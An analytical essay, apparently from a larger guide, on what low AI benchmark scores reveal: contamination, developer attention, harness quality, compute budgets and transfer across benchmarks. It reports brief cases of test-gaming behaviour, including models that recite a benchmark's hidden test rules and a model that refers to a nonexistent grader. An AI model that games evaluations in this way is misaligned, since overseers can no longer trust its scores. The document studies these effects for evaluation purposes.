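The effect persists. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, they found at least one training item that was the same problem in different words or code. Laboratories' filters for removing test questions caught at most 6.5% of these items.

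Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning test, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half. Even when look-alikes of benchmark questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, their estimate of the natural rate, scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. Training on material that was similar only in topic barely helped.

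Most of the gains did not carry over to related benchmarks, which the researchers take as a sign of shallow learning. The evidence for that conclusion is weak for MuSR. The related benchmark was so hard for Olmo 3 that it scored near chance both before and after, so the scores could have failed to reflect an improvement.

DeepSWE, as Epoch AI describes it, consists of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 of them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on both versions for two stronger models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks are harder. Even if overly specific preparation caused all of it, each model kept about four fifths of its score.

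Preparing a model for a domain also does more than teach it a format. *How2Everything* (2026), a project on writing instructions for everyday procedures, applied the same further training to Olmo 3 at several stages of its pretraining. The gains from reinforcement learning were much larger at the later stages. If the training had taught only the expected layout of an answer, the model should have gained about as much at the early stages. A model whose developers neglected the domain may therefore lack more than familiarity with the test, and a forecaster cannot assume that a few examples of the format would supply what is missing.

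### Where laboratories put their effort

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) treats benchmarks as incentives and models a laboratory that puts its effort wherever a benchmark's scoring rule offers the best return. For thousands of benchmark questions, the paper also estimates which method would improve a model with 4 billion parameters using the fewest resources. The method was fine-tuning for 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning for 35% and more pretraining for 14%. Questions in the pretraining group typically took 29 times as many resources to improve on as those in the fine-tuning group.

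Most benchmarks weight every question equally, so a laboratory that wants a higher score should start with whatever fine-tuning can fix. If it has done so, most of the remaining failures will need more than fine-tuning. In a domain that nobody has worked on, the fine-tuning gains are still available. A forecaster therefore has good reason to treat equal scores in the two domains differently, although the estimates come from one small family of models and the laboratory's behaviour is an assumption of the theory.

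Two other models support the same conclusion, with similar limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which benchmarks reward reasoning and coding more than consumers need, so a company that follows the scores invests more in those skills. The simulation assumes this mismatch, based on the benchmarks of 2023. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proves that, in its model, firms gain more from steering benchmarks towards their own strengths as the stakes rise. If a laboratory helped design a test, that is therefore some evidence that it was already good at the tasks.

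Barber and Denain's interviews are better evidence of what laboratories do. Interviewees told them that mathematics and coding came first and that office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, was growing quickly. One founder said laboratories look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. A domain where the work is neither probably got little attention, however difficult it was.

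### Signs visible from outside

The easiest sign of developer attention to check is whether laboratories report the benchmark when they release models. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in 2025. A company that publishes a score has a reason to raise it. But if a benchmark first appeared in release tables in June, that is little evidence that developers worked on it for a model whose training ended in May.

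A public practice set makes a benchmark easier to prepare for. ARC-AGI-2 came with 400 public training tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public games against 110 private ones, and the ARC Prize Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. Developers can prepare without the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that models averaged 62.3% when their training text was selected to match the benchmarks' practice questions, and 62.4% when it was selected to match the test questions.

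Companies that sell training environments in the domain are another sign of developer attention. Barber and Denain mention public bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks, job advertisements for labs' own environment teams, and partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling on biology workflows. A partnership makes it much more likely that the partners built training tasks, though it does not prove they did.

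A model's reasoning can suggest that it was trained on a benchmark's data. ARC-AGI puzzles are given to models as grids of numbers, each of which stands for a fixed colour in the version people see. The ARC Prize Foundation's prompt for Gemini 3 mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, yet in its reasoning the model correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Chollet and colleagues infer that ARC data was well represented in training, whether by accident or on purpose, but say they cannot measure how much it helped. The puzzles have been public since 2019, so some of that data might have come from ordinary web text.

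Kimi K3.1 Pro showed more specific knowledge of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for agents. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when the model was asked to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. While working normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

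A model's general familiarity with being tested is a weaker sign that its developers worked on the domain. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes running Kimi K3 on the company's own biology benchmarks. The model's output mentioned the test setup in about 61% of runs, and sometimes included discussion of a grader that did not exist. But its biology results were close to those of Opus 4.6, while its coding scores matched those of much stronger models. Its developers had apparently trained it on many graded tasks, but that is no reason to think that many of those tasks were in biology.

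The last sign is whether related benchmarks rise together. Selecting text for one set of school science questions also raised scores on other science tests, so real work on a domain should raise scores on several of its benchmarks. One benchmark rising alone suggests narrow preparation or leaked questions. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80% of GSM8K's test problems word for word, with their answers, but none from MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark. Its high GSM8K score is therefore poor evidence that anyone had prepared it for mathematics. If benchmarks in every domain rise at once, the more likely cause is general capability, which belongs in t.

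### From signs to a range for a

The value of a depends on the chance that developers worked on the domain in time and the chance that such work would have prepared a model for which C is true. If C says that light fine-tuning would be enough, the second chance is close to 1. A laboratory's full effort should rarely fail to bring out a skill that needs only a few thousand examples. A value of 0.95 seems reasonable, so a is close to the chance that the work took place.

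Finding a sign that a laboratory trained for a domain should usually move the estimate further than failing to find one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the laboratory did so, and that a model would reveal knowledge of the test's format in 40% of cases with such training and 5% without it. Seeing this sign would raise the chance of training to 77%, while not seeing it would lower the chance only to 21%.

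The ranges below are judgements that nobody has calibrated against laboratories' private records. The last column uses the earlier example, with a prior of 0.6, a false-pass rate of 0.02, little transfer (t = 0.2) and a good harness (q = 0.9).

| What an outsider can see | Range for a | Probability of C after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| No signs, few paying customers and no automatic way to check answers | 0.02–0.15 | 0.55–0.52 |
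| A public practice set or some commercial interest, but no sign that laboratories used it | 0.15–0.5 | 0.52–0.41 |
| Several laboratories report the benchmark, or firms sell environments for the domain | 0.5–0.8 | 0.41–0.27 |
| Both of these, and related benchmarks are rising or the model knows the format | 0.8–0.95 | 0.27–0.17 |

Estimating a precisely matters more when a is high than when it is low, so a rough estimate is usually enough for a neglected domain. Moving a from 0.02 to 0.15 changes the answer by about 3 percentage points, while moving it from 0.8 to 0.95 changes it by 10.

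### How these estimates go wrong

People often count effort that didn't go into the model being judged. The 1,455 teams in the 2025 ARC Prize contest worked hard on ARC-AGI-2, but on their own systems. Their work didn't change the weights of any laboratory's model, so it shouldn't affect the value of a for that model unless the laboratory adopted the teams' data or methods before training. The same applies to academic groups that fine-tune open models. Their failures may be a reason to lower the prior for C if the models and budgets were comparable, but laboratories can completely neglect a domain even when it has a popular contest.

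Developers may also have worked on a domain without saying so. Barber and Denain report that laboratories build some environments themselves partly to keep their priorities confidential. They also report that exclusive contracts with suppliers cost four to five times as much as ordinary ones, so laboratories evidently pay extra to keep some of this work to themselves. Disclosure can come late and by accident. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

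Of all the work developers leave unpublished, failed attempts mislead forecasters most, because successes usually become public. Suppose light fine-tuning would be enough for a high score in 60 of 100 domains that show no outward sign of attention. Laboratories quietly work on 20 of the 100, chosen without knowing which are promising. About 12 of those 20 are workable, and the laboratories succeed in 11. Leaving aside transfer and faulty tests, the other 89 domains all produce low scores, and light fine-tuning would be enough in 49 of them, or 55%. If laboratories had quietly worked on 50 domains, the figure would be about 44%. A forecaster who finds no signs of attention in a lucrative domain with easily checked answers should therefore suspect a failed attempt, and set *a* well above the 0.02–0.15 in the first row of the table.

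## Judging how well the test drew out the model's ability

The most direct way to learn about elicitation quality, q, is to test one model twice and change only the setup. A large difference between the scores must then come from the setup. In 2026, several groups did this on ARC-AGI-3.

### One model, several scores

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of puzzle games. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the model's release, called the score scandalous. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's own staff were puzzled. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. It had also won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a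 game released after the model's training data ended. Either the puzzle games required quite different abilities, or the test was preventing the model from using abilities it had.

When the staff first read some of the model's attempts, the model seemed slow-witted, spending a long time on each move and making little progress. Then they noticed that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and inferences behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, and the model began to lose its record of past moves.

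OpenAI kept the model's reasoning between moves and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. OpenAI's own products use both settings. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Each game is worth 4 points, so the gain equals a little over six games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

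The 7.8% came from a separate, semi-private set of games, so comparing it with the 38.3% is a mistake. It is also unclear which set is easier. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation described the public games as easier, but its current testing policy calls them harder.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and a company is more likely to look for faults in a test after a surprisingly low score than after a surprisingly high one. It also did not publish a score for either setting alone. But ARC Prize later found the same kind of effect in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. In the table, the provider's harness is the harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

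| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Each score comes from a single run, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The provider's harness was also cheaper at every level. At maximum effort, the run cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the provider's harness by December.

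The standard column shows a misleading plateau. Moving from medium to high effort added 16 points, the next step added 4.5, and the last added 3.4. Someone with only those scores could reasonably have put the model's limit in the sixties, but changing the harness at maximum effort added another 36 points.

The same cause may explain the odd result at the bottom of that column, where the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With reasoning switched off, a model has to do its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness lets it carry forward. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

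A more ambitious harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games much further, to 95.35%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Their method inflated the score a little, because they reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They could also study the public games while they worked. Still, the same model has scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games.

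### What the scoring rule hides

Under ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring, a model that needs ten times as many actions as a human would earn 1% for a level, but the ARC Prize Foundation stops official runs well before that to save money. Later levels also count for more. In a five-level game, the first level carries 1/15 of the weight and the last carries 5/15. A model that finishes only the first three levels scores 6/15, or 40%, if it matches the human baseline's efficiency, and 10% if it takes twice as many actions. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% at the benchmark's launch. A model would get that score by finishing only the first level, at human efficiency, in about one game out of 13.

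ARC Prize found that the leading models either fail to grasp a game or play it about as efficiently as people. It had expected many slow successes, which the squared rule would score near zero. With the provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. For models like these, a very low score mostly means unsolved levels. Readers can check this in the replays that ARC Prize publishes.

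### When the skill belongs to the harness

Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses, let them see only three of the public games, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. The results were extreme. With Duke University's harness, for example, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 and 0.0% on BP35. ARC Prize (2026) describes a similar harness that won a prize for a small open model in June. It turns the state of the game into Python variables, and the model writes and runs code to choose its next action.

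The Foundation discounts scores from hand-built harnesses because people supplied much of the skill, which is also why Chollet discounts a chess program's play. It also argues that success with such a harness on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example only partly supports this. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had been shown, so the harness apparently worked on one new game and failed on another.

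The Foundation also concluded from the 97.1% that the format in which models receive the games does not hold them back. That seems right, but it does not show that the rest of the setup works, and four months later OpenAI found the problem with memory.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet then ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that every customer can use and that nobody developed for ARC-AGI-3. Companies might then use different settings, which makes comparisons less fair, but Chollet found this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

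Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *AI4AI at Test-Time* how much of the work a harness can take over. They asked strong models to build harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on four tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs and goals. The builders saw 195 sample questions with answers, and the researchers tested the harnesses on 3,900 questions. The best harness raised the weak model's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91 with no training.

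Most of the gain came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code, which the builders wrote to track who had seen what, sort questions by type and force answers into the right format. One of the four tests, BigToM, was regular enough for fixed rules to answer it. Getting the model to reason at greater length contributed much less. The remaining errors were mainly in questions that were hard to answer with rules, such as those about what one person thinks another believes.

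If the effort budget B allows a harness like this, claim C is true. A company that only wants the task done doesn't need to care which part of the system does the reasoning. But the success is poor evidence about similar tasks, because someone would have to write new code for them. Before seeing the results, a forecaster who wants to know about the model itself should restrict B to the kind of general settings that Chollet accepts.

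### How much a larger computing budget helps

A model may also fail because the evaluator stopped it too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured how often this happens. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with up to 100 tasks each, using the same simple harness for every model.

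The researchers allowed 5 to 30 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, used compaction when the history grew long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers. Each model tried every task ten times. In five attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other five it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. An attempt ended early if the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of attempt.

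| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
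| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The margins on the two large gains are nearly as wide as the gains themselves, so an individual model could easily gain almost nothing or more than 20 points. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, and the average gain is less than one and a half problems.

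The tiny gain of 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro is measured from a budget of 16 million tokens, the largest in common use. Some published budgets for the benchmark are only about 473,000 tokens, and a forecaster with a score from one of those shorter runs can't use the gain to rule out the budget as a cause of failure.

Letting the model answer again helped on all five benchmarks. The best answer in an attempt beat the first by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it was not.

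These gains partly reflect the scoring method, because the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any answer in it was correct. When they counted only the first answer or only the last, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. A skill that appears only in the best of several answers is useful to someone who can recognise the best one. Programmers can do this easily with software tests, but patients with medical questions have no such check.

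McFadyen and colleagues also found that a fixed token budget can increasingly understate what newer models can do. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models' scores generally kept rising as the budget grew. The newer models improved mostly by solving harder problems and solving them more consistently, rather than by using fewer tokens. If an evaluator keeps the same budget each year to make scores comparable, q may therefore fall. Six models is a small sample for such a trend, but scores were also still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models tested on a set of 71 computer security challenges.

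### Adequate labour

Joel Becker and a colleague at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, make a broader version of this argument in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post on the blog joelbkr. They say that a model has had adequate labour if it could spend tokens until its performance levelled off. For someone who cares about cost, the limit instead comes when the model has spent more than a person would on the same task.

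By that standard, many tests stop too early. WeirdML's machine-learning problems would probably take a person a few hours, at a cost of hundreds of dollars in wages, but running the models costs a few dollars at most. On PaperBench, which tests the ability to replicate research papers, people scored about twice as high as the best model but had four times as long. PostTrainBench allows ten hours, but some models stop after two to four, even though longer runs tend to score higher.

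These results don't measure how the models would do with more time or more attempts. Longer runs on PostTrainBench might score higher, because the attempts that go well are the ones that last. The best evidence in the post comes from METR's RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Scores kept rising as METR's staff gave models more attempts and kept the best one, though the staff had expected them to level off. Keeping the best attempt works on RE-Bench because a model can usually see its score as it goes. Scores within a single long attempt typically did level off.

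Becker's claim is about many benchmarks, but HealthBench shows that it does not hold for all. According to the post, METR does not yet know which tasks benefit from more tokens. Large projects that divide into parts seem to benefit, as do experiments where it is easy to try many options. When a model scores low on a task of either kind, a budget far below the human cost is a good reason to choose a low q.

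### Why a longer test does not cure a bad setup

A score from 300 tasks depends less on which tasks happened to be chosen than a score from 30, but the extra tasks don't correct for a harness that suits the model badly. Repeated tests on a shared harness don't correct for it either.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out how much this matters for rankings of models. They used results from nine benchmarks for agents, each run with two or three harnesses, and split the variation in scores by its source. Let M be the variance that comes from lasting differences between models. Let I be the variance that arises because models suit some tasks better than others, H the variance that arises because they suit some harnesses better than others, and e what is left over. With n tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models is:

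reliability = M / (M + I/n + H/h + e/(nh))

A value of 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. As the number of tasks grows, the terms containing n shrink toward zero, but H/h does not change. If H is twice as large as M, reliability with two harnesses cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks there are. With eight harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8.

In the real data, reliability for the models themselves ran from 0.15 to 0.84. An infinite supply of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.1, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, only from 0.148 to 0.153. But the same benchmarks were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, for judging which combination of model and harness works best.

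These estimates are rough because there are so few harnesses per benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, the agreement between two harnesses about which models are better was 0.15, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. The estimates also concern rankings, so they don't give a value for q. But they show that a model's score in one harness can be precise and still be a poor guide to what the model can do. Hardy and colleagues also found that changing the harness often changes which tasks get solved without changing the total, so two harnesses that both give 20% may be bringing out different skills.

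### Spurious and real failures

If a forecaster can read the transcripts of failed attempts, each failure is evidence about q. In its 2024 guidelines, METR sorted failures into three kinds. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it and the same fix would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions and a model that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget unspent. A failure is real if nobody knows an obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Between these are trade-offs, where a fix helps on this task but may do harm on others. For example, a model that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could be told to hurry, but it would then make mistakes on other tasks.

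METR suggested some signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject can usually spot one, and the same failure tends to recur in the same direction. Failure on easy tasks points to a problem with the setup, as do large swings in score between attempts at one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. Evaluators were to fix spurious failures and rerun the test, or count those attempts as successes, but let real failures stand. METR described this advice as informed guesswork because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by these rules.

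In 2024, METR gave the difficulty of fitting everything important from a long task into a model's limited context as an example of a real failure. By 2026, compaction, which eases this problem, was an ordinary setting. A failure with no obvious fix may still be fixable, so a forecaster whose budget includes weeks of engineering should not treat every real failure as permanent.

Transcripts can also mislead people about why a model failed. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff used AI tools to compare 160 replays with the correct strategy for each game, then checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but did not act on it. In one game it noticed that objects moved as mirror images, but then got sidetracked by comparisons with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble turning its observations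 into a theory.

A model that loses its reasoning after every move would behave in much the same way. OpenAI's experiment used GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not prove that the harness caused GPT-5.5's wandering, but it makes ARC Prize's conclusion much less secure. Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character, then kept that belief and got stuck on the second level. Transcripts are useful for finding where an attempt went wrong, but finding out why requires removing the suspected cause and running the test again.

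### Choosing a value for q

Four questions cover most of what a forecaster can find out about q:

- Is the score still rising as the computing budget grows? If so, the test stopped too early, and q is low for any claim whose budget allows more.
- What do the transcripts show? Lost memory, cut-off answers, early stopping and mistakes about the tools all lower q.
- Are the failures spurious or real? If most are spurious, the score is nearly worthless as evidence against C. If they remain after someone has fixed the spurious ones, q is higher.
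- Has any variant of the test succeeded? One honest success within B settles the matter in favour of C, whatever the other scores were.

Testing more variants makes a false pass more likely. If 20 variants each have an independent 2% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 33%. Testers should therefore rerun any passing variant on questions they didn't use to choose it.

A flat curve is harder to interpret than a rising one. Suppose the usual test has a q of 0.5. Of the prepared models that fail it, half need a larger budget and half are blocked by a harness fault that a larger budget can't fix. An evaluator then allows ten times as many tokens, which is enough for the models that needed a larger budget, and the score stays low. The larger test has a q of 0.75, so a low score on it is stronger evidence against C. In the earlier example of a targeted domain, with a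 prior of 0.6, the probability of C falls to 0.32, compared with 0.45 after a low score on the usual test.

But no increase in the budget can raise q above 0.75, because a quarter of prepared models would fail at any budget. GPT-6 Astra's scores with the standard harness had nearly levelled off, but the real obstacle was memory. On HealthBench, more tokens added almost nothing, while further answers added 14 points. When McFadyen and colleagues ran a long simulated cyberattack, two models levelled off within the budget. Sonnet 4.5 seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. A flat curve rules out only a shortage of whatever the evaluator varied.

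The ranges below are judgements, like those for developer attention. The last two columns use the earlier examples of a targeted domain (a = 0.9) and a neglected one (a = 0.1), both with little transfer (t = 0.2), a prior of 0.6 and a false-pass rate of 0.02.

| What is known about the test | Range for q | Probability of C, targeted domain | Probability of C, neglected domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known fault affects this kind of task, or the score is rising steeply with budget | 0.1–0.3 | 0.58–0.53 | 0.60–0.58 |
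| One generic harness and one budget, and nobody has read the transcripts | 0.3–0.6 | 0.53–0.41 | 0.58–0.56 |
| The provider's own settings, a flat curve, and failures that look real | 0.6–0.85 | 0.41–0.25 | 0.56–0.54 |
| All of these, and several different harnesses fail in the same way | 0.85–0.95 | 0.25–0.16 | 0.54–0.53 |

Most published scores belong in the second row. Moving one to the third row takes a few reruns and some reading. This is worthwhile in a domain developers have targeted, but in a neglected domain it changes little if the model lacks the skill. ARC-AGI-3 was four months old when OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it by changing two settings. The model must already have had considerable skill at the games, and much of that skill may have come from training on other things.

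## Allowing for transfer from general capability

A model may do a task well without being trained for it, because training on mathematics, software and much else has taught it most of what the task requires. The variable t is the chance that this has happened, assuming that claim C is true. Outsiders can't observe t directly, but they can usually see the model's scores on dozens of other benchmarks, which predict fairly well how it should do on a new one.

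### Predicting one score from the others

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman explained this with a single general ability that no test measures directly. Latent factor models apply the same idea to AI. They assume that a few hidden abilities produce an AI system's scores, and they estimate those abilities from the scores. "Latent" here means only that nobody observes the ability directly, and is unrelated to effort budgets.

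Epoch AI's Capabilities Index assumes just one ability. Epoch AI gives each model a capability g, gives each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness m, and connects them by an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(g − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If m is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%. On a multiple-choice test, the curve starts at the guessing rate instead of zero. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the known scores. The models need not all be tested on the same benchmarks, because those tested on two link the scales of both. The index now covers 41 benchmarks, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering.

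Suppose a model has a capability of 160, judging by its other scores, and takes a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. It should score 88%. If it scores 30%, it has performed like a model with a capability of 146. Whether that is surprising depends on how uncertain the prediction was. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version of the index with better-justified estimates of that uncertainty.

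When every model scores near zero, the curve fits best with a very high difficulty. Each model's expected score is then also near zero, so it shows no gap from the actual score. This often happens with neglected benchmarks. The forecaster then has to judge the difficulty another way, such as from how models do on tasks with similar steps.

The index carries some information about tests outside it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a set of notes by chrisg777 on the paper behind the index, reports that the index's capability estimates explained about 75% of the variation in METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can complete. Single benchmarks typically explained 62%. Some explained more than the index did, but each of those shared at most 13 models with METR's data.

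### How closely scores move together

A rank correlation measures how similarly two benchmarks rank models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's mathematics scores therefore predict its coding performance almost as well as another coding test would.

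A correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, so one benchmark is a weak basis for predicting another. Several benchmarks together predict it much better. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on the same 12 benchmarks, and predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of paid or agentic work from the other 11. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation in scores on those four, while the average of the other scores explained 77%. The typical error using that average was about half a standard deviation, so a score one standard deviation below its prediction would be unusual but not extraordinary.

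Principal component analysis describes all the correlations at once. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variance, and its largest weights, on 12 benchmarks, were all positive and fairly similar.

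In other analyses, one factor explains more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Zhu's first component explained 79%. Both analyses used scores from the same leaderboard, so they do not independently confirm each other.

### Why mixing years inflates the figures

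Suppose coding skill and chess skill are unrelated among models released in the same year. The average score on each rises by 10 points a year, and individual models vary around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation within any one year is zero, but across four years of models it is 0.83, because newer models are better at both.

Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that its scores for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) split models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. The earlier group had only eight models and the later one four, so the drop is only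 suggestive.

Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark before looking for a common factor. The largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error includes no fall. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, similarly found that the dominant factor among open models seemed to be largely a stand-in for the number of parameters. Zhu reports that removing the effect of model size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

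These corrections remove real progress along with the inflation, since newer and larger models are better. A forecaster predicting whether this year's models will beat last year's on a new benchmark can use the pooled figures, but someone comparing two models from the same autumn needs the lower, corrected ones.

### One deep ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant component. In what it calls the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent world, there are many abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Models improve at all of them together only because customers want them all and developers keep paying for the work.

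Both explanations fit the correlations, but they have different implications for a domain that developers have neglected. If the deep explanation is right, a strong model should do well there anyway, so t is high and a low score is informative. If the contingent explanation is right, t is close to zero and a low score is evidence of little except neglect. The published correlations can't show which explanation is right, since they come largely from benchmarks that developers watch.

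The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is one piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models with high values on it tended to do well on tests of agents and poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Anthropic's, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI regards it as weak evidence.

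Such profiles persist in newer models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the overall index, compared with 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. These differences are about as large as the step from one OpenAI release to the next, but much smaller than the 36 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024.

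Epoch AI suggests that laboratories' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world than the second component is. Such spending would make less sense if one ability determined performance on every task. But Epoch AI also notes that training on this data might improve other skills.

There is older evidence for the deep world. Early language models trained on ordinary web text beat systems built for particular language tasks. Zhang and colleagues' finding of one dominant factor after equal fine-tuning also supports the deep world.

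As a compromise, some researchers score models on several skills, or factors. A model might be strong at science and weak at vision, for example, and each benchmark draws on the factors in different proportions. The number of factors found depends partly on the method. Zhu cites one study that found three in 27 tasks and another that found eight in 44 benchmarks. In Zhu's own tests, replacing the average score with three factors raised the explained share of variation in the hidden scores only from 77% to 81%, and the advantage disappeared with a different kind of statistical model. Separate factors are therefore worth using when a task clearly depends on one of them, but the general score already captures most of the predictable variation.

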